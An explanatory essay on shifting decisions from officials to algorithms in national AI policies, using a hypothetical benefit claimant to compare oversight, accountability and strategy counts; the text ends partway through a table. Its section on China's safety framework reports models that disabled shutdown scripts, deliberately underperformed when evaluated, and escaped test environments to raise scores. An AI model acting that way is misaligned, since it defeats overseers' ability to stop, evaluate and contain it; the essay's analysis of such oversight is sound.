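# Shifting decisions from humans to algorithms: the concern in national AI policies

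## What does it mean to hand a decision to an algorithm?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person or a group. Public agencies use it to grant or refuse welfare benefits, assess tax and issue fines. Banks use it to make credit decisions, and employers use it in hiring. The system need not involve artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that learn from data.

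Governments have handed decisions to algorithms for decades. Norway automated its housing benefit in 1972, which *Law and algorithms in the public domain* (Schartum, 2016) describes as the country's first fully automated legal decision process. In the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). National AI policies are newer, and in them many governments worry that people will stop being responsible for important decisions once machines make them. Judging that worry requires knowing what passes from the person to the machine, which varies a good deal because a decision involves more than one act.

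### The steps of a decision

Engineers who study automation usually split a task into stages. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A machine can take over one stage and leave the others to a person. A decision under law needs a slightly different list: choosing the rule, gathering the facts, applying the rule to them, approving the result, and answering for it.

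A hypothetical law grants housing benefit to tenants whose "monthly income" is below 2,000 euros. Leila, a tenant, normally earns 1,700 a month. In March her employer also paid her 600 in overdue wages, so the tax register shows 2,300 for that month, and the agency refuses her claim. She would qualify if the agency averaged her income over a year, which would give 1,750 a month, but the law does not specify whether to average.

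Somebody has to fill that gap, and doing so is part of choosing the rule. Schartum gives real examples of such gaps. A benefits law may use the word "week" without saying whether a week has five, six or seven days. "Retired person" may come to mean anyone who appears in a certain combination of pension registers, because those are the data a computer can read. An official can leave such questions until a case raises them, but a program needs the answers in advance, so a project team of agency staff and outside experts settles them all before the first claim arrives, usually out of public view. The team can get the law wrong. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that when the Dutch student finance agency turned the rules on travel expenses into software, an administrative court rejected the agency's reading of them.

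### Four ways to refuse the same claim

The agency could have refused Leila under any of four arrangements.

| Step | An official decides | A system recommends, an official decides | A system decides, an official may intervene | A system decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rule | Legislature; the official fills gaps | Legislature; the software team fills gaps | Legislature; the software team fills gaps | Legislature; the software team fills gaps |
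| Gathering facts | Official | System; the official can add to them | System | System |
| Applying the rule | Official | System | System | System |
| Approving the result | Official | Official | Nobody, unless an official steps in | Nobody |
| Answering for it | Official and agency | Official and agency | Agency | Agency |
| Where a person can still change the outcome | At any step | At approval | Until the refusal takes effect | Only afterwards, if Leila objects |

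A human case worker may notice the jump in March, phone the employer and disregard the back pay, but she may also do worse than a machine would. In the old Dutch student grants office, Bovens and Zouridis write, officials knew their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also gave young women smaller grants, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, argues more generally that human judgement is also a "black box", with its own bias, laziness and error, and that modern states have long run on systems and rules. To criticise delegation fairly, one has to compare the machine with officials like these.

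In the second arrangement, decision support, a system scores or recommends and a person formally decides. Leila's case worker sees a screen that reads "refuse". How much of the decision is then her own depends on her working conditions. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* lists what an official may need, including enough time, access to the source information, an understanding of the system and the practical ability to reject its output. If she has ninety seconds per claim and cannot see the payslips, she will not find the back pay. She may also fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that a system's recommendation shapes in this way. The Dutch grants office had roughly reached that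 point by the early 1980s. Its officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

In the third arrangement, the refusal goes ahead unless an official stops it. Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, works partly like this. When a claimant does not qualify for a benefit, its system sometimes refuses the claim automatically and sometimes alerts a case worker. A person will look at Leila's claim if a sudden rise in income triggers the alert, but not if only a missing document does. That trigger was written by someone and is as much a part of the rule as the income ceiling.

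In 1986, the Dutch student finance agency adopted something close to the fourth arrangement. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Zouridis and colleagues describe how discretion, the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes, passes from case officers to programmers and data analysts who never see an individual case. They could redefine "monthly income" for every later claimant, including Leila.

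Policy documents often reduce all this to the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook, treats automation as a spectrum and distinguishes a human "in", "on" and "over" the loop. A human is "over" the loop when, for example, a nurse reviews a model's judgement about a patient's eligibility for emergency care before anyone acts on it. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), the loop metaphor comes from control engineering, where a person takes a place in a circuit of sensor, controller and actuator. Decision systems have no such circuit, so the metaphor fits them poorly. Their information arrives from many sources, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to those sources. It is safer to ask which of the five steps the person performs and what she can see while performing it.

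### Rules, trained models and language models

The four arrangements do not specify how the machine gets from Leila's facts to a refusal. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian agencies, distinguishes traditional systems, which might calculate a payment from a formula in legislation, from specialised systems, which make predictions, sometimes using machine learning.

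If people wrote the rules, somebody chose "latest month", and Leila can in principle find that choice and argue that it misreads the law. A model trained on past cases contains no written rule like this. Its developer chooses the data and the outcome to predict, and the agency chooses the score at which it refuses a claim. The model might rate Leila's claim 83% likely to be ineligible because similar earlier claims were. She can correct her own data, but she will struggle to challenge a statistical weight, and if past officials were unfair to people like her, the model may have learned that unfairness.

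Unlike the older systems, a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read her payslips and covering letter, and it might well pick up the back pay. It can also draft the refusal, with reasons, but those reasons are generated text and may not match whatever produced the result. The company that built the model probably did not have housing benefit in mind, which widens the distance between the developer, who builds a system, and the deployer, who uses it to make decisions.

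In practice, written rules can be as hard to inspect as a trained model. The Dutch child benefit and tax systems ran on plain calculation, yet Zouridis and colleagues found their decision rules virtually untraceable, even for IT experts, after years of additions to old software. Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) likewise does not limit the problem to opaque models. The nature of the decision may matter more than the technology. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the more a decision requires individual human discretion, the less appropriate an algorithm becomes. Leila's claim looks like arithmetic except for the back pay, which calls for discretion.

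### Responsibility, accountability and related terms

Delegation means giving a system all or part of a decision that a person used to make. Loi and Spielkamp stress that the person who delegates a decision can answer for it and the machine cannot.

Responsibility belongs to the person or body to whom a decision can fairly be attributed, with the praise or blame it earns. If the case worker had the payslips in front of her and ignored them, she is responsible for the refusal. If her manager allowed her ninety seconds, much of the blame moves to the manager. (Where nobody controlled or could foresee what the system did, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

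Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The housing agency is accountable to a tribunal that can make it explain why it refused Leila and then overturn the decision, even if nobody at the agency is to blame. Legal liability is narrower still. It is a duty, which a court can enforce, to bear the consequences of a harm, typically by paying for it. If Leila loses her flat, whether the agency or the developer owes her compensation does not depend on blame alone. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes accountability, responsibility and liability as "closely related yet different" and warns that their meanings shift across cultures and languages. This makes national policies harder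 to compare.

Human oversight is a person's monitoring of a system's outputs, with the power to change or stop them. EDPS calls it "meaningful" when it is more than a formality and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Nav tells claimants that they may express their view, get an explanation, object, appeal, and have a case worker assess the application. Oversight happens inside the agency and can help Leila without her doing anything, whereas contestability requires her to know that a computer refused her, work out why, and object.

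### The concern at full strength

When a system decides alone, the people who defined "monthly income" never saw Leila's claim, and others must defend a refusal they did not make. Australian practice shows this separation unusually clearly. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts federal bills, and its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires any provision authorising automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility. Typically the law provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person, usually a minister or senior agency official. Under such a law, the refusal of Leila's claim would count as the decision of a department head who has never heard of her. She could complain to a named person, but nobody would have judged that she should go without the benefit. As these decisions reach the millions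 and the case workers who knew how to decide claims without the system leave, the state comes to exercise power over people through a procedure that no one in particular directs.

Better software would not remove this concern. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose program follows sounder principles than the government asked for, but the government does not understand what the program does. Citizens might get better decisions, but on the democratic theory they draw on, a government's duty to answer to the people it governs is part of self-government, whatever the results.

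Zouridis and colleagues point out, however, that in formal terms nothing changes. Programmers work under ministers and senior managers just as case officers did, and those managers must still approve each new application. If the managers understand what they approve, responsibility has moved up the organisation rather than disappeared. The dispute is largely about whether they do understand it.

Only some automated decisions deserve this much worry. The EDPS gives benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit as examples of consequential ones. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for more scrutiny of decisions that could seriously harm someone than of those whose effects are short and easy to reverse. The degree of automation is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a decision needs. Loi and Spielkamp observe that a risk score that only assists a criminal court may deserve more attention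 than the fully automatic translation of company news. A decision that looks minor can also matter because of how its result is used later. The income figure that the Dutch tax computers determine goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide who gets means-tested support. A decision has significant societal impact if it seriously affects someone's income, home, work, health or liberty, or if one system repeats it across so many people that it amounts to public policy. The second condition includes decisions that aren't about any individual, such as where to send police patrols.

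### What a strategy, guidance and a statute can compel

How much a government's statement of this concern helps Leila depends on the document that contains it. A national AI strategy sets goals and principles for a whole country, usually without legal force. Canada's 2017 strategy is widely regarded as the first, and *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts 95 by the end of 2025. A strategy may influence budgets and later laws, but Leila cannot enforce a promise in it that humans will stay responsible for important decisions.

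Official guidance is written for the people who build and run the systems. The UK Government asks departments to apply all of its *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* both to decisions made without human judgement and to decisions where a system assists human judgement. An agency that ignores guidance may have to explain why to an auditor or an ombudsman, but guidance does not normally create rights. OPC says in its own note that such notes are neither official policy nor a comprehensive statement of the law.

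A statute binds the agency, and courts enforce it. It can bar the system from making decisions without express authority, specify who is responsible for the result, or give Leila the right to have a person review her claim. If the agency refuses the review, she can take it to court.

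## How often do national AI strategies raise this concern?

Several teams have counted what AI policies contain, but none has produced a reliable figure for this concern. The closest is 69%, the share of 36 prominent documents on AI principles that call for human control of the technology. Governments wrote only 13 of the 36. The largest recent count of national strategies has no category for the concern. Many official documents touch on it, so it is fair to call it common, but there is no sound basis for estimating the percentage of governments that share it.

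To count how often strategies raise this concern, researchers start with a codebook, a list of themes to look for. They read each document, mark the themes it contains and add up the marks. The result depends heavily on the list. If it includes accountability but not human review, a promise that a person will check every refused benefit claim may be marked as accountability, as something else, or not at all.

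### The 74 strategies

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 of the 95 national strategies they had found. They first read the strategies to find recurring themes, which they sorted into goals, approaches and principles. They then reread them all, marking each theme 1 if it was present and 0 if it was not, and kept the passage that supported each mark. For instance, they counted a line about new university courses in AI in Spain's 2024 strategy as support for national AI research.

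| Theme | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Nearly every government promises ethical AI, but under a third make human rights a goal. The gap is a little narrower than it looks, because Faveri and Bhasin code human rights as a goal separately from human rights as a principle that AI must respect. The 23 strategies are those with the goal, so the count would leave out a government that treats rights purely as a limit on what AI may do.

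The codebook has no code for human oversight, human control, accountability or a right to appeal, so the totals don't directly show how often strategies discuss whether humans or algorithms make decisions. The closest codes are "human-centric", "safe and responsible AI" and explainability.

The lack of a code for this concern seems to be weak evidence that strategies seldom raise it, even though Faveri and Bhasin built their list from what they read. The list also has no code for accountability, which other teams found in most AI guidelines when they looked for it, and Faveri and Bhasin themselves describe growing agreement on "transparency and accountability". They probably filed such passages under a broader code. A strategy that guarantees human review of every refused benefit would then get a 1 for "human-centric", and so might one that contains only a statement that AI should serve people.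 Strategies may still contain less about accountability than ethics guidelines do, because they are largely plans for investment and skills. Finding out would require coding the 74 strategies again with the right categories.

### Older counts of ethical principles

Before anyone had this many strategies to compare, researchers counted principles in AI ethics documents of all kinds, from companies and charities as well as governments. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) summarises three of these earlier counts and adds a larger one. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covered 84 documents, Hagendorff covered 21 that he judged relevant to the international debate, and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) covered 36 prominent ones. *Worldwide AI Ethics* covered 200 documents from 37 countries.

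| Count | Documents | Nearest category | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Responsibility | 71% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | Accountability | 77% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Accountability | 97% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Human control of technology | 69% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 58 (the US part of the 200) | Freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty | 38% |

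The figures for accountability here range from 71% to 97%. They come from different samples and use different definitions, so the range isn't evidence of a rise or of a disagreement about the facts.

Fjeld's category "human control of technology" fits the concern best. It includes several demands, among them human review of automated decisions and the ability to opt out of them, while the ability to appeal falls under accountability. These demands would help Leila, the tenant whose housing benefit claim failed because of one month's back pay, in different ways. With human review, a case worker could look at her payslips. With an opt-out, a person would decide her claim from the start, if she knew to ask. Control in general might mean only that someone at the agency can switch the system off. The 69% therefore cannot be read as the share of documents that would give her any particular one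 of these protections.

One of Corrêa and colleagues' principles is very close to this concern. They define it as preserving "the autonomy of human decision-making", whether a person chooses alone or people choose together. But they group it with democratic values and technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to supply its own technology. A document that promotes home-grown AI systems without addressing who decides would therefore count the same as one that requires a judge to pass sentence. Even with this broad category, only 38% of the American documents qualified, making it the sixth most common principle among them.

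Fjeld and colleagues found that government documents were the least likely to refer to human rights, at 46%, compared with 67% for intergovernmental bodies, 80% for civil society and 88% for private companies. The government figure represents only six of 13 documents, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the newer count of 23 strategies out of 74. Governments appear more willing to promise ethics in general than to name the rights that an automated decision might breach.

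### Counting measures instead of mentions

Recording only whether a strategy mentions a concern gives a single sentence the same weight as a chapter. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) instead coded each policy measure in the strategies of 22 countries and the European Union, 1,829 measures in all, or about 80 per strategy. They then distinguished three ways a government can treat responsibility.

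The least demanding category is deferral, where the strategy contains nothing specific about responsibility. In the middle category, called orthodox technology assessment, the government flags a problem but leaves it to the ordinary political process without proposing measures. The most demanding, responsible research and innovation, requires specific measures, protection for rights and interests, participation by the people the technology affects, and an effort to steer the technology towards social values. A strategy that expressed alarm about computers refusing benefits but proposed nothing would fall in the middle category, although a simple count of mentions would score it as high as a strategy that set up an appeals body.

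Djeffal and colleagues examined whether a government's general approach to AI predicts how its strategy treats responsibility. They sorted approaches by how strongly the state intervenes and by whether it mainly promotes AI or mainly contains the risks. They found that approach and treatment of responsibility were largely independent, so readers can infer little about how a country's strategy handles responsibility from whether the country favours markets or regulation.

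In the study, however, "public responsibility" means a government taking charge of AI's effects on society, which is not quite the responsibility at issue here. A government could consult citizens, fund research on bias and reach the top group even if no identifiable official answered for the refusal of Leila's claim. The study is therefore good evidence of how seriously governments take AI's social effects, but only indirect evidence of whether they worry about delegating decisions.

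*Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* (Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma, 2022) examines the role of people in twelve strategies, including those of China, the United States, India and the European Union, rather than counting principles. It found that the strategies focus mainly on creating new technology, with much less attention to how people would use it and how work and institutions would change around it. The selection of strategies ended in May 2020, when Africa, Oceania and South America had no national strategies, so the finding describes only the first wave. Still, it suggests one reason the concern is hard to count, which is that a strategy with little on how officials and software will work together will also have little on which of them decides.

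### Laws and international agreements

Human oversight is more prominent in documents drafted as law. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) collected 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and a legal researcher coded six of them by hand. Human oversight was a key theme of two, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024. It was not a key theme of the 2019 recommendation from the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), the G20's 2019 statement or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

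Six documents are very few, and a theme can be present without being key. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines put "human agency and oversight" first among their seven requirements, yet oversight is missing from the key themes listed for them. The safer reading is that oversight gets more emphasis when officials have to write enforceable duties, perhaps because a law can require it of an organisation. Policies of this narrower kind are not rare either. Green (2021) surveyed 41 that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms.

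Golpayegani and colleagues also found that accountability, a core principle for the EU's expert group, is less prevalent in the AI Act and its accompanying guidance, which instead discuss enforcement, compliance and the chain of companies behind a system. The word became less common just as Europe was assigning legal duties to developers and deployers, so counting it would wrongly suggest that Europe had lost interest in accountability. They think gaps remain, notably for data providers and model developers, but the Act is legally binding, while the earlier guidelines, which used the word more, were not.

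### What the counts leave out

AI policy documents often mention a concern without committing anyone to act on it. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, 98% contain guidance with no legal force, and only 2% offer practical tools for applying a principle. Even among the governmental documents, only 18.7% propose binding rules, so the imbalance is not just a result of including companies and charities, which cannot make law.

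A mention in a strategy can still have practical effects. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma point out that strategies steer research funding and public purchasing, which a government can use to create demand for particular features. If a strategy says that benefit systems must let an official override the result, and the purchasing department takes this seriously, suppliers will build the override. Reading the strategies can't show whether officials then use it.

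Documents can also use the word "accountability" to mean different things. Most in Corrêa's collection use it to mean that developers answer for what they build. Some place accountability on users, and at least one, a set of principles for businesses, extends it to the algorithms themselves. A program cannot answer for anything, so a firm that holds its algorithm accountable has only shifted the blame. A count of documents that mention accountability would still treat those principles the same as a document that names a responsible minister.

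Explainability has a milder version of this problem. All twelve strategies in Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma's study treat it as important, but many reduce it to technical transparency, the ability to see inside the model. Leila needs somebody to tell her that the agency looked only at March, and she doesn't need to see inside the model for that.

Language also limits the counts. Faveri and Bhasin report that they left out 11 strategies because these were not in English, but the appendix to their paper marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages. Six of those are Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. Another ten strategies were not publicly accessible. Corrêa and colleagues worked in five European languages and found 11 documents from China and one from India. They warn against concluding that such countries have no debate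 of their own. The counts don't show whether the missing governments worry more or less about delegated decisions.

The 74 strategies come from fewer than 74 countries, because Faveri and Bhasin counted both the original and the update when a government had published both. Governments that revise their plans therefore count more in the totals. Many of the documents are also old. Almost two thirds of Corrêa's date from 2017 to 2019, and 2019 is the most common year among the 74 strategies, with 18. Much of this evidence therefore reflects what officials thought about AI before they had language models that could read a claimant's letter and draft the reply. Faveri and Bhasin note that newer plans give more weight to safety frameworks, computing power, control over national data, and talent. They found another 30 strategies in preparation at the end of 2025.

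Faveri and Bhasin think earlier comparisons of strategies, including Dua, Singh and Shehu's *The ethics of national artificial intelligence plans* (2025), mostly record common themes at a surface level. The criticism partly applies to their own study. To measure this concern properly, a team would need separate codes for a person making the decision, a person reviewing it, a right to appeal and a named body accountable for the result. It would also have to record whether each is a hope, a funded plan or a legal duty, and read the strategies in their original languages.

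### The same strategies promote automation

National AI strategies also express the opposite view, that governments should automate more. Faveri and Bhasin's codebook may lack an entry for human oversight, but it has one for automating public-sector processes, which they list among the widely shared approaches. The 2024 strategies of Bangladesh and Israel present automation as a way to improve public services and free staff for more valuable work. *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government* (van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi, 2023) is devoted to how European national strategies promote AI in government.

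A government can consistently want both automated services and human responsibility. It can let software calculate pensions and have people handle the cases that call for judgement. But the code's full name, "Automate Processes, Increase Efficiency and Transparency", implies that the three go together, and they don't necessarily. The Dutch tax and child benefit systems were automated without being transparent.

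The harder conflict is over staff time. Strategies justify automation partly by the hours it saves, but human oversight takes time. If an agency automates housing benefit and moves its case workers to other duties, few people remain who could ring Leila's employer about the back pay. Keeping enough case workers to review every refusal properly would lose much of the saving. A strategy can promise both time savings and oversight without putting a figure on either, and a codebook that marks each theme as present or absent won't show that they conflict.

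## What do governments say would be lost?

Governments give four main reasons for keeping people in charge of important decisions. A machine may fail to treat someone as an individual. It may leave no official who can answer for the result. It may keep running when somebody ought to stop it. In war, it may decide who dies. Policy documents often group these concerns under a phrase such as "human-centric AI", although the concerns call for different protections. For example, an emergency switch would let the housing agency halt a faulty benefit system, but it would not make anyone check Leila's payslips.

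### Individual treatment

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the 2018 report that prepared the ground for France's AI strategy. Its introduction, on the AI for Humanity website, warns against letting "black box algorithms" govern society. Villani's main objection is that nobody can properly defend a decision that nobody can explain. He thought this intolerable when the decision controls access to credit, work, a home, justice or medical care.

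Villani also worried about how a score affects the person who is supposed to judge. A judge who sees a prisoner rated as dangerous will find it easier to accept the rating than to study the file and order a release that would then need defending. Leila's case worker is under the same pressure when the screen shows "refuse". Villani acknowledged that software does not tire, whereas judges sometimes free fewer prisoners late in the day than in the morning.

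In China, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives people the right to "accept or reject AI-provided services" and to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time. It also says suppliers should offer vulnerable groups "appropriate alternatives as necessary". Few democratic governments have stated a right to refuse AI so broadly. But as their American translators point out, the norms do not specify any means of enforcement or any punishment for breaking them.

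The international texts express the same worry in terms of dignity. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says "persons should never be objectified" when they interact with AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists dignity and "autonomy of individuals" among the values that organisations using AI should respect.

This language covers two different claims. Leila may want her circumstances taken into account, or she may want a human to do it. A better program could meet the first claim by averaging her income or reading the payslip that shows the back pay, but no program could meet the second. Villani's demand for explanations fits the first claim and China's right to reject AI fits the second, but most of these documents do not specify which is meant. The distinction mattered little when software could only compare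 a number with a threshold, because considering someone's circumstances required a person. Now that language models can read a claimant's letters, a government has to know which of the two it promised.

### Officials who can answer

China's 2021 norms state that "humans are the ultimately responsible entities" and tell people not to evade their responsibility or avoid investigations into it. UNESCO asks states to make sure they can always attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Companies and ministries are legal entities, so a government could satisfy UNESCO by declaring the housing agency responsible for refusing Leila, even if no individual in the agency could explain the refusal.

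Villani wanted a procedure, set in advance, for tracing responsibility to a human being. He didn't settle who that should be, but proposed studying options ranging from holding the person who makes the decision responsible to holding the algorithm's creator responsible. He particularly feared that judges and police officers who follow a system's advice would feel less responsible for their actions.

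The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) allocate responsibility in more detail than the other national texts discussed here, though mostly with companies in mind. A committee appointed by the electronics ministry based them on seven principles, or "sutras", which it adapted from a report for the country's central bank. The committee wants developers and deployers to stay "visible and accountable", with liability that depends on what each of them did, how much harm was likely and whether they took proper care. It allows for policy, technical and market-led ways of holding them to account. This is a workable start for dealing with a faulty credit model. It helps less when an agency refuses someone a benefit, because the claimant needs an official who can explain and change the decision, and the agency faces almost no market pressure.

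The meaning of these texts depends heavily on the word "ultimately." Australia's practice of attributing a computer's decision to a senior official would satisfy that wording, even though the official has never considered the case.

### The power to intervene

In China's documents, the meaning of human control changes while the wording stays almost the same. The 2017 development plan already promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by the German think tank MERICS. In the 2021 norms, the requirement that AI stay "always under human control" comes straight after the individual's rights to refuse it, withdraw from it and switch it off, so control there belongs at least partly to the person the AI affects.

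The later safety framework is mostly about preventing loss of control. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, issued the first version in 2024 and has revised it every September since. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that version 2.0 called for a control system "at critical stages" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats that AI must remain under human control at all times and gives reasons that nobody was giving in 2021. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the shutdown script when ordered to shut down, and of other models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of a test environment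 into real outside systems to improve their scores.

These are serious reasons to want a switch, but the operator or the state controls it, and a system that stops whenever an official tells it to could still refuse every housing claim in the country without anyone reviewing the decisions. Sheehan and Singer add that, for the Chinese Communist Party, AI that escapes human control has also escaped the party's control. The older concern still appears in Chinese guidance. *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, includes "Control Remains with Humans" and "Life Above All Else" among nine ethical principles. These are headings, though, while the safety framework sets out countermeasures to match its risks.

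In India, the committee wrote that humans should, "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems". The qualification could cover systems too fast for anyone to supervise, such as those that block fraudulent card payments, but it could equally cover an agency that finds supervision too expensive. The principle does not distinguish between the two. In its principles for finance a few months earlier, the central bank wrote more simply that AI should defer to human judgement. Another of the committee's seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", favours innovation only when all other things are equal, so it would be a little unfair for critics to take it as proof that the control clause is empty, although the guidelines do not explain how to tell when other things are equal.

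The United Arab Emirates' national strategy aims for world leadership in AI by 2031. A charter the country added in 2024 refers to the "irreplaceable value of human judgment" and calls for people to correct AI's errors and biases. South Africa's 2024 National AI Policy Framework makes "human control of technology" one of its pillars and calls for human involvement in critical AI decisions. Neither phrase specifies how many cases an agency must have a person review, or what information that person needs to overrule the system.

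### Life-and-death decisions

Governments are more willing to say which act a human must perform when the decision is lethal. UNESCO's Recommendation states that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", but only "as a rule". Villani reported the French position that people bear ultimate responsibility for lethal force and that AI should assist, not replace, those who make and carry out decisions.

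The most specific promises concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with it that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

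The 2024 joint statement with China is narrower than the 2022 American one because it requires only that a human make the decision to launch. That decision starts with gathering and analysing facts. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, so the 2024 statement is satisfied. The 2022 wording also covers the actions that inform the president, where automation bias would cause harm. All of these are declarations of policy, and outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear command system to check whether a government follows them.

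States have found it much harder to agree on conventional weapons, partly because they cannot settle what counts as autonomous. Villani described a continuum from landmines through missile defences to machines that choose their own targets. A definition could be so broad that it covers weapons armies already rely on, or so narrow that it covers almost nothing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could allow a commander to approve an operation without approving each target. China told other governments in 2022 that it would treat weapons as unacceptable only if they combined several features, including operating without any human intervention and being impossible to stop once launched, so adding an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon.

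On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The agreement does not yet settle what a human must decide before a weapon fires.

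### Where the phrases came from

National texts resemble one another partly because their drafters read the same international ones. The OECD recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse it, including the European Union. Its influence extends beyond them because the G20, which includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, drew its own AI principles from it in June 2019. More countries participate in UNESCO's recommendation on AI. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) lists all six Gulf monarchies as participants in the UNESCO recommendation and none as participants in the OECD's.

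Some of the wording can be followed from one text to the next:

| Phrase | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| "Human determination" | OECD principles, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021, as "human oversight and determination" |
| "Human agency and oversight" | EU expert group, 2019 | OECD principles, as revised in 2024 |
| "Human control of technology" | Fjeld and colleagues' count of AI principles, 2020 | South Africa's framework, 2024 |

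South Africa seems to have taken the phrase in the last row from Fjeld and her colleagues, who invented it as a category for sorting other people's principles. Several more of the country's pillars, such as "professional responsibility", match their categories.

Similar wording does not prove that one text borrowed from another. China's line about humans being ultimately responsible closely resembles UNESCO's rule that AI can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability", but China published its norms in September 2021, two months before UNESCO adopted its text. Drafts of the UNESCO recommendation had been circulating since 2020, so either text could have influenced the other. The evidence of borrowing is firmer for Scotland, whose AI strategy drew on the OECD principles, according to the *Appendix*, a comparison of international texts by Australia's Victorian Law Reform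 Commission.

The 2024 revision of the OECD principles made the power to intervene much more concrete. The 2019 text called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which few officials could have turned into an instruction. The revised text calls for human agency and oversight, and adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. It also changed what people harmed by a system should be able to challenge, from its "outcome" to its "output". The OECD does not present this as a narrowing, and it may not be one. But in Leila's case the output is the word on the case worker's screen, and the outcome, losing her benefit, matters more to her. Neither version requires anyone to hear her objection, though both call for information that would help her make it.

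Policy drafters copy promises from one another, along with the qualifications that limit them. The OECD wants safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". India wants final human control as far as possible and explanations as far as technically feasible. American drafters used the phrase "where appropriate".

### The United States from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper. The last of its five principles, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human, where appropriate. If the system fails or makes a mistake, or if someone wants to contest the result, the Blueprint says a person should promptly consider the problem and be able to fix it. This process should not burden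 the public unreasonably, and the staff who run it should be trained.

Some of it became binding on federal agencies in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025.

| Protection | Blueprint, 2022 | Instructions to agencies, 2024 | Instructions to agencies, 2025 |
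|---|---|---|---|
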